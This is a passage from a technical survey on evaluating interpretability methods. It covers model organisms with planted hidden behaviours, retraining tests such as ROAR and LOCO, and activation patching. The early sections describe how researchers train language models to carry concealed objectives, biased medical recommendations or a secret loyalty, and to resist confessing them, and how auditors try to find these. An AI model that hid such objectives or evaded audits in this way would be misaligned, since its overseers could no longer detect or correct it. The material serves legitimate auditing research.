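- The *logit lens* feeds activations from a middle layer straight into the model's output step, which shows the words they favour.
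- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for the way representations change from layer to layer.

### Ways of training in a behaviour

The most direct way is to train on demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant already behaves as intended.

Researchers can also train the model on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an assistant called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model trained on these documents shows the behaviour when its instructions say it is PRISM-4.

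Preference pairs consist of two replies to the same prompt, and training makes one more likely relative to the other. Szablewski and colleagues taught false facts about baking using pairs that differed in a single fact, such as an oven temperature of 450°F in the preferred reply and 350°F in the other. The usual algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), acts only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can make both less likely and leave the model unable to write sensibly. Wang, Bau and Wallace saw this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) when they trained models to favour low doses for Asian patients. With plain DPO, 70% of the models' responses contained no readable answer. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred reply cut this to under 2%.

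### Checking that the behaviour depends on the trigger

Wang and colleagues measure the behaviour rate, *r*, which is the share of questions containing the trigger on which the model gives the target answer. They also measure the counterfactual rate, *r*_c, which is the share for the same questions with the trigger removed, for instance by changing the patient from Asian to Caucasian.

A model that recommended the lowest dose to everyone would have *r* = 1 and *r*_c = 1. It would look perfect on *r* alone, although it ignores race. The answer key would then be wrong, and an explainer that correctly reported "low doses for everyone" would score lower than one that reported a racial bias.

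A similar thing happened with another of their biases, a preference for aggressive treatment of young patients. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the most aggressive option for 30% of young patients and 23% of others. In 12 models trained with DPO, these rates averaged 63% and 34%. Wang and colleagues required the rate for young patients, *r*, to be at least 60% and the rate for others, *r*_c, to be at most 30%. Only 2 of the 12 models met both conditions. Across all three biases and every training method, 163 of 603 models passed. Each rate comes from only 50 test questions, so a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 6 points, and some models near the limits may have passed or failed by chance.

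Wang and colleagues made the biased answer medically correct in only half of the training cases that contained the trigger, for much the same reason that Zhou and colleagues flipped labels. They also trained on cases without the trigger, where the target was the medically correct answer.

### Checking that ordinary outputs don't give the behaviour away

If a model's ordinary replies reveal its behaviour, an investigator can guess the behaviour without reading the activations, so a high score is not evidence that reading them helped. Szablewski and colleagues checked for this by giving an investigator only the models' normal replies to prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Most models' replies did not reveal it. The exceptions were the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, which the researchers left out of their main results.

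The outcome of this check depends on the prompts. When asked about military history, the remaining submarine models mention submarines in roughly three out of four replies. The check therefore supports a claim about auditors who don't yet know which topics to ask about.

Asking the model to explain itself can also reveal the behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from 10 pieces of information. Each model had to follow a decision tree that used between one and four of the 10. To control what the models' explanations would reveal, they trained a third of the models to give the true reason for a decision, a third to cite irrelevant facts, and the rest to answer without a reason.

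Zhong and colleagues kept only models with over 95% accuracy on validation examples. This is good evidence that a model follows its tree, but it is weaker for the deepest trees, which have 16 branches, each covering roughly 6% of inputs. A model that got most of one branch wrong could still pass.

An investigator then saw 10 of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted its decisions on new inputs.

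| Information given to the investigator | Models that give no reason | Models that give the true reason | Models that give a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, a gradient-based method, was the best tool that used the model's internals. On models that gave the true reason when asked, it looks helpful compared with the decisions alone, but asking worked better. A benchmark that didn't include asking would have credited the tool for information the models could have given directly.

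Relevance patching also helped more than these accuracies show. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the investigator identified the facts each tree used, penalising both missed and wrongly named facts. In the models that gave no reason, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The investigator often found the right facts but not the exact thresholds needed for its predictions.

### Models that hide their behaviour

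Other studies train the model to conceal its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams of people investigated a model trained to write replies that scoring systems would rate highly and to hide this objective. Three of the teams found it. Wang and colleagues say the study measured how often the behaviour occurred but reported none of their own further checks on the model's abilities and naturalness.

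Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours that range from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia. They confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama 3.3 70B did. They also trained the models to resist confessing and measured how often they still confessed under prompts they had not seen in training. They did not make the behaviours equally strong across models, so some models may have been easier to audit just because they showed their behaviour more often.

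The answer key for these models is also incomplete, because it lists only the planted behaviour. The original model may already have had other quirks, and an investigator who reports one of those instead is marked wrong.

The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, investigators found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the models had learned it from synthetic documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% when they had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or change a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. Someone who tested only the easier models would have concluded that these tools help.

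### The same behaviour trained in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models from two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how often the behaviour occurs. Besides the submarine behaviour, they planted eight false facts about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food.

Six of their seven training methods add the behaviour to a finished model, using demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated* training, is meant to resemble how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident. It repeats the preference-pair stage of OLMo's original training, with less than 2.5% of the pairs changed or added to teach the behaviour.

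They adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the methods produced similar behaviour rates. In the OLMo models, training raised the rates from 3% to around 30% for the cake facts, from 3% to around 12% for Italian food and from 21% to around 77% for submarines. They report that every model's rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's rate for the same behaviour, except for the OLMo cake models trained on synthetic documents, whose rates were slightly lower.

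The match is less close than this suggests. Repeating the cake training with the data in a different order produced one model whose rate was 9.5 percentage points below the integrated model's. Even a few points matter when the rate is low. One OLMo model showed the preference for Italian food in 9.2% of its replies and another in 14.5%, which is more than 1.5 times as often.

The submarine models are a better comparison because their rates are high and close together. Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between each model's activations and those of a reference model. The last column shows the total probability that the lens gave to words related to the behaviour.

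| OLMo submarine models | Behaviour rate, military prompts | Behaviour rate, other prompts | Probability of related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.0% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.21 |
| Demonstrations, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.4% | 0.69 |

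The logit lens revealed the behaviour about 20 times as strongly in the bottom row's model as in the top row's, although the top model mentioned submarines slightly more often. The bottom model also mentioned them in 4 of 1,000 replies to unrelated prompts, so the two models don't behave identically. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that such small differences remain.

Activation oracles gave similarly uneven results. Integrated models were generally among the hardest to read with oracles and steering, but otherwise the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour and sometimes with the original model. Training the submarine behaviour on new data also changed the scores, even when the models were matched for how often they showed the behaviour. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, where the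 explainers recovered little.

They also trained 96 *students*, models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model's replies. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models, but in 16.3% on students matched for how often they showed the behaviour. The researchers suggest that the artificial style of the original training data makes a behaviour easier to read, and that this doesn't happen with students because they learn from their teacher's ordinary replies.

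A low score in these tests doesn't always mean the explainer made a mistake. The oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and the models almost never show the behaviour on such prompts. A model might represent submarines only when a military subject comes up. An oracle that didn't mention submarines would then be correctly describing the activations it received, and the answer key would still be correct about military prompts.

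### Traces left by narrow training

Many model organisms do carry signs of their behaviour on unrelated text, which makes them easier to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms built from seven language models. They ran 10,000 passages of random web text through each organism and its original model. For each of the first five positions *j* in the text, they computed

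δ*ⱼ* = average of ( *hⱼ*(organism) − *hⱼ*(original) ),

where *hⱼ* is the activation in a middle layer.

The passages were unrelated to the planted behaviour, yet 20% to 80% of the top 20 words decoded from these differences fitted the training topic. The differences also worked as steering vectors. When Minder and colleagues steered a model trained on risky financial advice this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

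An investigator that had these results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. One that had only ordinary replies and could ask up to 50 questions identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the constant signal arises because the training data are too uniform. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict the texts better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the training texts in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the constant signal were a form of overfitting.

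So the procedure that plants the behaviour can also plant a signal that the explainer picks up. The answer key is still correct, because the model was trained on text about cakes and does give the false advice. But a model that learned a bad habit from varied data may have no such signal. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of one in models that had been through broad training for chat.

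Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated texts into the training data. Even one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and equal amounts lowered their investigators' grades to 2 out of 5 or less. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered the scores twice, raised them twice and made little difference in the other four. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate constant. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the drop in grades may have come from weaker behaviour.

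### Ability and naturalness

Wang and colleagues argue that an organism should also resemble its original model in other respects. They compare the two on four further measures:

- **Knowledge:** the organism's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, as a share of the original model's. For the medical models they add accuracy on general medical questions.
- **Chat quality:** the score that a judge gives its conversations on a benchmark called MT-Bench, again as a share of the original's.
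- **Natural reasoning:** how hard it is to tell its solutions to maths problems from the original's. If a judge picks the right model with accuracy *d*, the score is 2(1 − *d*), up to a maximum of 1. Guessing gives 1, and an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5.
- **Natural activations:** the share of words decoded from the activation differences that don't relate to the behaviour, using Minder and colleagues' method.

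Two models can have the same behaviour rate and score very differently on these measures. Two of Szablewski and colleagues' cake models showed the target behaviour equally often, but one repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation.

Mixing in chat data, a common remedy for activation traces, made the medical models' reasoning less natural by these measures in all six comparisons, because the models adopted the formatting of the added data. Bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning after one such mixture, compared with 1.5% in the original model. The medical models had almost no activation traces to begin with, so mixing could do little to reduce them.

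Wang and colleagues prefer to train with DPO and then average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × organism.

In a model biased towards aggressive treatment for young patients, the behaviour rate stayed about the same at *q* = 0.8 but fell below the paper's threshold at *q* = 0.6 or lower. As *q* fell, general medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original model's.

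### Retesting two released collections

Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' car-buying models with DPO to see whether these measures matter for explainers. Each retrained model followed the same decision tree as before and met the same 95% standard. The old models had kept 85.7% of the original model's chat quality but scored only 46.7% on natural reasoning, and retraining improved both.

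They then asked whether the models that improved most also became easier to explain. For the logit lens, changes in the four measures accounted for 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, beyond the effect of tree depth. The logit lens tended to improve more in models with larger gains in knowledge and chat quality. Of the eight other approaches, only circuit tracing showed a relationship that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and that relationship depended on individual models. No measure was significant by itself.

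The scores are also noisy. When Wang and colleagues ran relevance patching five times on one model with a three-level tree, the investigator's accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. They averaged the middle three of five runs to reduce the noise.

They also tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. The logit lens did better on models with more knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), better chat quality (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). These correlations are large, but 19 models spread over three behaviours and up to seven training methods can't show what caused them. For example, a training method could damage a model's chat quality and separately change how it represents the behaviour. The comparison on the car-buying models is stronger evidence because the decision tree stays the same.

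Among their own medical models biased by race, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (0.49), but among the models biased by gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). Closeness to the original model therefore doesn't make a behaviour consistently easier or harder to read.

How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning better predicted whether an investigator could find it from the replies alone (correlation 0.79). When models gave the answer favoured by the race bias, their reasoning mentioned race as a factor in 79% of cases, so even an investigator without access to the activations could often see race mentioned in the replies. For the age bias, the reasoning mentioned age in only 9% of cases.

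### Whether a score carries over to other models

The checks on *r* and *r*_c establish the answer key for a model organism, but they don't test whether a naturally trained model would store the same behaviour in a similar way. If it wouldn't, an explainer's score on the model organism may be a poor guide to how well the explainer does on other models.

Like Yang and Kim, Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that fails their easy test will probably fail harder ones. Minder and colleagues' traces support part of this argument, because they give explainers help that may be missing from a naturally trained model. But the retests weaken it. If training damages a model in a way that also makes its behaviour harder to read, as the logit lens results suggest, a method could fail on that model and still work on an undamaged one.

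Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each explainer on organisms made in several ways, with matched behaviour rates. An explainer that succeeds on all of them is less likely to be relying on a side effect of one training method. The training of their integrated models is the closest to natural training, but the researchers still wrote the relevant data for a single purpose and added it at one stage. They expect that a behaviour a model acquires from many sources throughout training would be harder to find.

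## Retraining the model without the cue

A researcher can remove a cue from the training data, train a new model, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. The term *retraining test* refers to two versions of this experiment. In one, the researcher chooses the cue, for instance by erasing the laterality marker from every X-ray, and the result could be used to check many explainers. In the other, the explainer's output determines what is removed from each image, and the explainer's score is the accuracy lost after retraining. Both are meant to show what the original model relied on, but they measure the accuracy of a new model.

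### Remove and retrain

The second experiment was developed to fix a problem with a quicker test. To check a heat map, researchers often cover the pixels it marks as brightest and see how far the model's accuracy falls. But the model wasn't trained on photographs covered in grey pixels, so accuracy may fall because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

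Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Train a network, and have the explainer score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour of the data set.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.
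5. Compare the results with two controls that ignore the network: a random choice of pixels, and a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

Accuracy should fall faster when the explainer is better. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs in ImageNet (many kinds of object), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds).

| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
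| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random choice | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods did worse than random choice here and at every other level of removal, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the basic methods. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each noisy map before averaging did far better than everything else.

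### Why surviving accuracy doesn't rule out reliance

If accuracy stays the same after retraining without the cue, a network can do the task without it, but the original network may still have relied on it. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature *x*₁. If a retrained model reaches the same accuracy with *x*₂, the test rejects an explanation that correctly named *x*₁.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can make a good explanation look bad. They remove pixels in several steps because they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once every copy of a redundant feature is gone. This works only if the explainer eventually marks every copy for removal, but a faithful explainer need not highlight a copy that the original network ignored.

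A fall in accuracy after retraining without the cue is better evidence that the original model relies on it. If no network could exceed 80% without the cue and the original scores 90%, the original must use the cue, by the same argument as with Zhou and colleagues' flipped labels. The retrained network's accuracy is only a rough estimate of the highest accuracy possible without the cue, because another training run might do better. If the explainer removed half the image, the fall shows that the original needed something in that half, but not which part.

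The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining also shows how the new model can differ from the old one. Each input has 16 features of the form

*xᵢ* = *aᵢz*/10 + *dᵢη* + small noise,

and the label depends on whether *z* is positive. Only four features contain *z*, but all 16 contain *η*, which is irrelevant to the label and much larger. The researchers ranked the 12 features without *z* as the most important, which they consider the worst possible ranking. When they removed those features from a fixed linear model, its accuracy soon fell, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started to remove the other four.

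But those 12 features are suppressors, like the patient's age in Haufe and colleagues' blood-pressure example. A linear model can use them to estimate *η* and subtract it, so a model trained on all 16 features will generally give them weight. The fixed model lost accuracy because it relied on them. The retrained model can do without them by combining the other four features to cancel *η*. The retraining test correctly shows that the task doesn't require the 12 features, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the first model didn't use them.

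### Leave-one-covariate-out importance

Statisticians have long used the first kind of retraining test to measure how much a variable adds to prediction. They call it *leave-one-covariate-out* importance, or LOCO, where a covariate is an input variable. If *V* is a measure of predictive quality, *f* the model fitted to all the variables, and *f*₋ⱼ the model fitted again without variable *j*, then

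LOCO*ⱼ* = *V*(*f*) − *V*(*f*₋ⱼ).

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recommends measures of this kind for much the same reason that Hooker and colleagues gave. The usual alternative, shuffling one variable's values and running the original model on the result, creates combinations of values that were absent from its training data.

A variable's LOCO score depends heavily on which other variables are in the data. Suppose *Y* = *X*₁ + noise, and a second variable *X*₂ has correlation *ρ* with *X*₁, both with variance 1. A linear model fitted to both gives *X*₁ a weight of 1 and *X*₂ a weight of 0. If we drop *X*₁ and fit again, the new model uses *ρX*₂ instead, and the average squared error rises by 1 − *ρ*². The increase is 1 when the variables are uncorrelated, 0.19 when *ρ* = 0.9 and about 0.02 when *ρ* = 0.99, even though the original model relies on *X*₁ equally in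 all three cases.

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that when two variables are perfectly correlated, both have a LOCO of zero even if they are highly predictive. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) regards the importance of one variable in such a set as impossible to estimate. That is true if only the data are available, but querying a trained model can separate the variables, as in Janzing and colleagues' example of two equal features. *Feature Importance* (2023) distinguishes a feature's importance in a given fitted model from its importance in the population, and retraining measures something close to the second. Retraining shows how much a model of that type, trained in that way, can learn from the data without the cue.

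### Shapes that reveal the label

Another problem with ROAR is that the new network can infer the answer from where pixels are missing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new network can then use the position of the blank area to get the answer, so accuracy stays high and the explainer gets a very poor score.

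They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let *C* be the class, *M* the shape of the removed region and *x*′ the altered image, and let *I* measure how much one thing reveals about another. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the shape is known, and the test should measure this. The second is what the shape alone reveals. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, as it usually can when they all have the same colour.

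The leak is large in practice. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one explainer, a network given only the shapes reached almost 80% accuracy on it, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Rong and colleagues therefore filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape harder to detect. They compared two ways of ranking eight explainers, by removing the most important pixels first or the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a single fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling.

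The filled-in images are also closer to what the original network was trained on. Rankings with and without retraining now correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, so the researchers dropped the retraining. The resulting test, ROAD (for "remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per explainer, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. It also tests the original network, which ROAR doesn't. However, different versions of a test can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias.

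One such bias favours blurry heat maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished heat maps without using the image or the network. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out connected patches, whereas a sharper map leaves scattered pixels from which a network can infer the rest. In a test on bird photographs without any explainer, accuracy was 71% after removing half of each photograph as random pixels, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same size.

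Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while carrying no information about the model. In a version of their example, the label always equals *X*₁, and *X*₂ is random. One explainer highlights whichever input the model relies on, while another highlights *X*₁ regardless of the model. A retrained model can't predict the label without *X*₁, so the second explainer scores better.

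This may explain why VarGrad did well in the original experiment, where Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared seemed to remove whole objects. It doesn't explain why the basic methods did worse than random pixels, which are as scattered as possible.

### Recomputing the explanation after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address redundancy with *recursive ROAR* in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. For example, in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" alone, so a faithful explainer highlights only that word. Ordinary ROAR masks "great" and retrains, but accuracy stays high because the new model can use "liked". Recursive ROAR adds a step after retraining, which is to run the explainer again on the new model. If that model now relies on "liked", a faithful explainer will highlight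 it, and the next round will mask it too.

They tried both versions on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, using a linear model's weights as the explanation. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did worse, even though the weights describe a linear model exactly.

Madsen and colleagues scored each explainer on eight text data sets by how far accuracy fell below the level for random masking. They expressed this as a share of the largest possible gap, so 100% is perfect and a negative score is worse than random. Plain gradients scored 3% on film reviews with an LSTM and 25% with RoBERTa, a transformer. Integrated gradients with RoBERTa scored 35% on the film reviews but −28% on artificial reasoning questions.

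The drawback of recomputing is that after the first round, the explainer is explaining a retrained model instead of the original. The word "liked" matters to the retrained model but may never have mattered to the original. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates explainers for a type of model, not for one particular trained model.

Recursion doesn't stop the label from leaking either. Suppose the explainer highlights "bad" in negative reviews, and the researcher masks it there. The word then remains only in positive reviews, so it becomes a sign of praise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make an explainer look worse than it is but never better.

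Another fix is to train one model in advance on inputs with random parts missing, so that it gets used to gaps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this to the model that will be explained, and can then run the recursive test without retraining. This suits a developer who is still training the model, but an auditor of a finished model would be testing an altered copy. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) instead train a separate model on randomly masked inputs and use it to score every explainer. This model can't adapt to the shapes of any one explainer's masks, but ideally it learns the probability of each label given the visible features, so its scores also describe the data rather than the model being explained.

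### Features with negative scores

Cai and colleagues found that the leak Madsen and colleagues describe could explain why popular explainers do worse than random. Many explainers give a negative score to a feature that counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so these features stay in the data.

Part of a handwritten 7 looks like a 1, and the explainer may give those strokes a negative score for the answer "7". ROAR then removes the other strokes and leaves a shape like a 1. In pictures of a real 1, the same strokes score positively, so ROAR removes them. In the altered data, a leftover 1 shape therefore indicates the label "7", and the new network can learn this rule. Cai and colleagues prove that such shared features become more informative about the label after removal.

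A stroke can get a negative score even when it supports the right class. A classifier turns raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the right class is "7", and a stroke adds 1 to the raw score for "7" and 2 to the raw score for "1". If those are the only two classes and they were tied before, the stroke lowers the probability of "7" from 0.5 to 0.27, so an explainer of that probability should give the stroke a negative score.

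Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. When they squared the basic methods' scores, so that large negative scores also counted as important, all three methods did slightly better than random.

Ranking by size still leaves redundant features in place, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest. They tested three versions. KEAR retrains the whole network from scratch, KAFT fine-tunes it from the original weights, and KAFT-C fine-tunes only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, KAFT-C is about 100 times as fast as KEAR. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pixels kept. Accuracy on the unaltered images was 94.4%.

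| Test | Better if | Random choice | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | lower | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| KEAR | higher | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| KAFT | higher | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| KAFT-C | higher | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

All three explainers fail ROAR and pass the other tests, and integrated gradients comes first in every keep test. Cai and colleagues count this in the tests' favour because they expected it from theory, but explainers are tested to find out whether such expectations hold. Under KAFT-C on ImageNet, integrated gradients did barely better than random for SwinT, a transformer, contrary to what they expected.

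The first two rows also give a reason for caution. SmoothGrad's top tenth of the pixels gave 83.5% and its bottom tenth gave 84.2%, compared with 63.3% for a random tenth. So KEAR shows that pixels with extreme scores are informative, but not that the positive ones matter more to the decision. Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the top and bottom results, because an effective explainer's top pixels should give the higher figure. By that standard, integrated gradients passes on this data set and the other two fail.

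Keeping only the highlighted pixels also replaces one error with another. An explainer that correctly names *x*₁ in Zhou and colleagues' example now passes, since *x*₁ is enough for high accuracy, but so does one that wrongly names *x*₂, because the retrained network can learn to use *x*₂. If the shape of the highlighted region reveals the label, this leak hurts the explainer in a removal test but helps it in a keep test. Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations computed for the true label can make that label easier to predict from the kept features than from the whole input. In their hypothetical example, a hospital note says the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" could make readmission look 80% likely when the full note supports only 55%.

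### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Cai and colleagues argue that freezing everything except the last layer keeps the test close to the original model. This does prevent some substitutions. If the earlier layers don't detect *x*₂ at all, a new last layer can't use it, and an explainer that names *x*₂ will fail.

But the earlier layers often detect things that the original last layer ignores. Training a new last layer on frozen activations is the same procedure as training a probe, and Ravichander and colleagues' probes could read a sentence's tense from networks that didn't need it for their task. An X-ray network might detect the scanner's texture but base its diagnosis on the marker. With the marker gone, a new last layer could learn to use the texture instead. KAFT-C therefore measures what a new last layer can do with the original network's internal features. This is closer to testing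 the original model than full retraining is, but it still doesn't establish what that model used.

Freezing the layers also brings back the problem that ROAR was meant to solve. The frozen layers are processing images unlike any they were trained on, so a low score may again reflect unfamiliar inputs. In the random-choice column above, the images are equally damaged in all three keep tests, but accuracy falls from 63.3% with full retraining to 19.1% when only the last layer is retrained. Guessing would give 10%. Retraining more of the network helps it cope with the altered images but also makes it less like the original model that was explained.

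### Predicting the next model

Retraining is the right test for a developer who wants to know whether deleting a cue from the data will change the next model. The developer cares about the new model, so whether it finds a substitute for the cue is part of the answer.

Suppose a hospital plans to erase the metal tokens from its X-rays before training a new pneumonia classifier. It should train several networks with the tokens and several without, because two runs on the same data can also differ. Even if the average accuracy is the same, the new classifier may still rely on the hospital. Most regions of Zech and colleagues' X-rays were enough to identify the hospital, so a new network could use those instead of the tokens. Erasing one cue at a time would miss this. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) describes the same problem with LOCO, which measures what each variable adds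 by itself and can overlook a group of variables that matter a great deal together.

The developer should therefore also repeat Zech and colleagues' comparison between pooled images and single hospitals. If the gap in accuracy remains, the new networks are probably using another cue to identify the hospital. Testing on X-rays from a third hospital would be more direct. If the networks trained without tokens do better there, erasing the tokens was worthwhile, even if accuracy on the original data didn't change.

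## Intervening inside the network

An *internal intervention* overwrites some of a network's activations while it runs, without changing the trained weights. It can test claims about which parts of the network carry a cue's influence on the output. Changing the cue in the input can show that the output depends on the cue, but not which parts are involved. Retraining can't show this either, because it produces a different network. The results of internal interventions are easy to over-interpret, however.

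### Restoring one activation

Suppose a language model must complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the milk to". The cue is which name appears twice, and the answer is the other name, "Mary". Many researchers have studied this task, called indirect object identification, in GPT-2 Small. The output measure is the model's raw score, or *logit*, for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".

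*Activation patching* tests whether the cue acts through a particular component, such as one attention head:

1. Run the original prompt *x* and save the head's activation.
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the changed prompt *x*′. The model should now favour "John".
3. Run *x*′ again, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from there.
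4. Check how far the output moves back towards its original value.

*Causal mediation analysis* adds a fourth run, in which the model processes the original prompt but the head's activation is replaced with the one from the changed prompt. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be the output when the prompt is *a* and the head has the activation it would have on prompt *b*. The values here are invented.

| Prompt | Head's activation comes from | Output |
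|---|---|---|
| Original | original prompt | *Y*(*x*, *x*) = 4 |
| Changed | changed prompt | *Y*(*x*′, *x*′) = −4 |
| Changed | original prompt | *Y*(*x*′, *x*) = 0 |
| Original | changed prompt | *Y*(*x*, *x*′) = 1 |

The three effects of changing the cue are

total: *Y*(*x*′, *x*′) − *Y*(*x*, *x*) = −8

direct: *Y*(*x*′, *x*) − *Y*(*x*, *x*) = −4

indirect: *Y*(*x*, *x*′) − *Y*(*x*, *x*) = −3.

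The indirect effect passes through the head, and the direct effect takes every other route. The two effects don't add up to −8 because the head's activation matters more on the changed prompt, where restoring it moves the output by 4, than on the original, where replacing it moves the output by 3. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with hints had the same structure, with the written reasoning in place of the head.

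In *ablation*, the researcher replaces a component's activation with a value that should carry no information about the input, such as zeros or an average over many inputs, and measures the change in the output. This method doesn't require a second version of the prompt.

An input-level test would give only the total effect of −8. Another network could show the same total effect without using this head at all, and patching would distinguish the two. But patching also puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself, in which the prompt repeats "Mary" while the head has the activation that goes with a repeated "John". The result shows what the head's activation can do in that mixed state. To conclude that the model relies on what the head represents, we need four further premises:

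- The patch acts through a pathway that the network also uses on ordinary inputs.
- The rest of the network doesn't compensate for the intervention, so the size of the effect reflects the head's usual contribution.
- The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement value.
- The head represents what the researcher thinks it represents, such as which name appears twice.

Researchers have found evidence against each of them.

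### Dormant pathways

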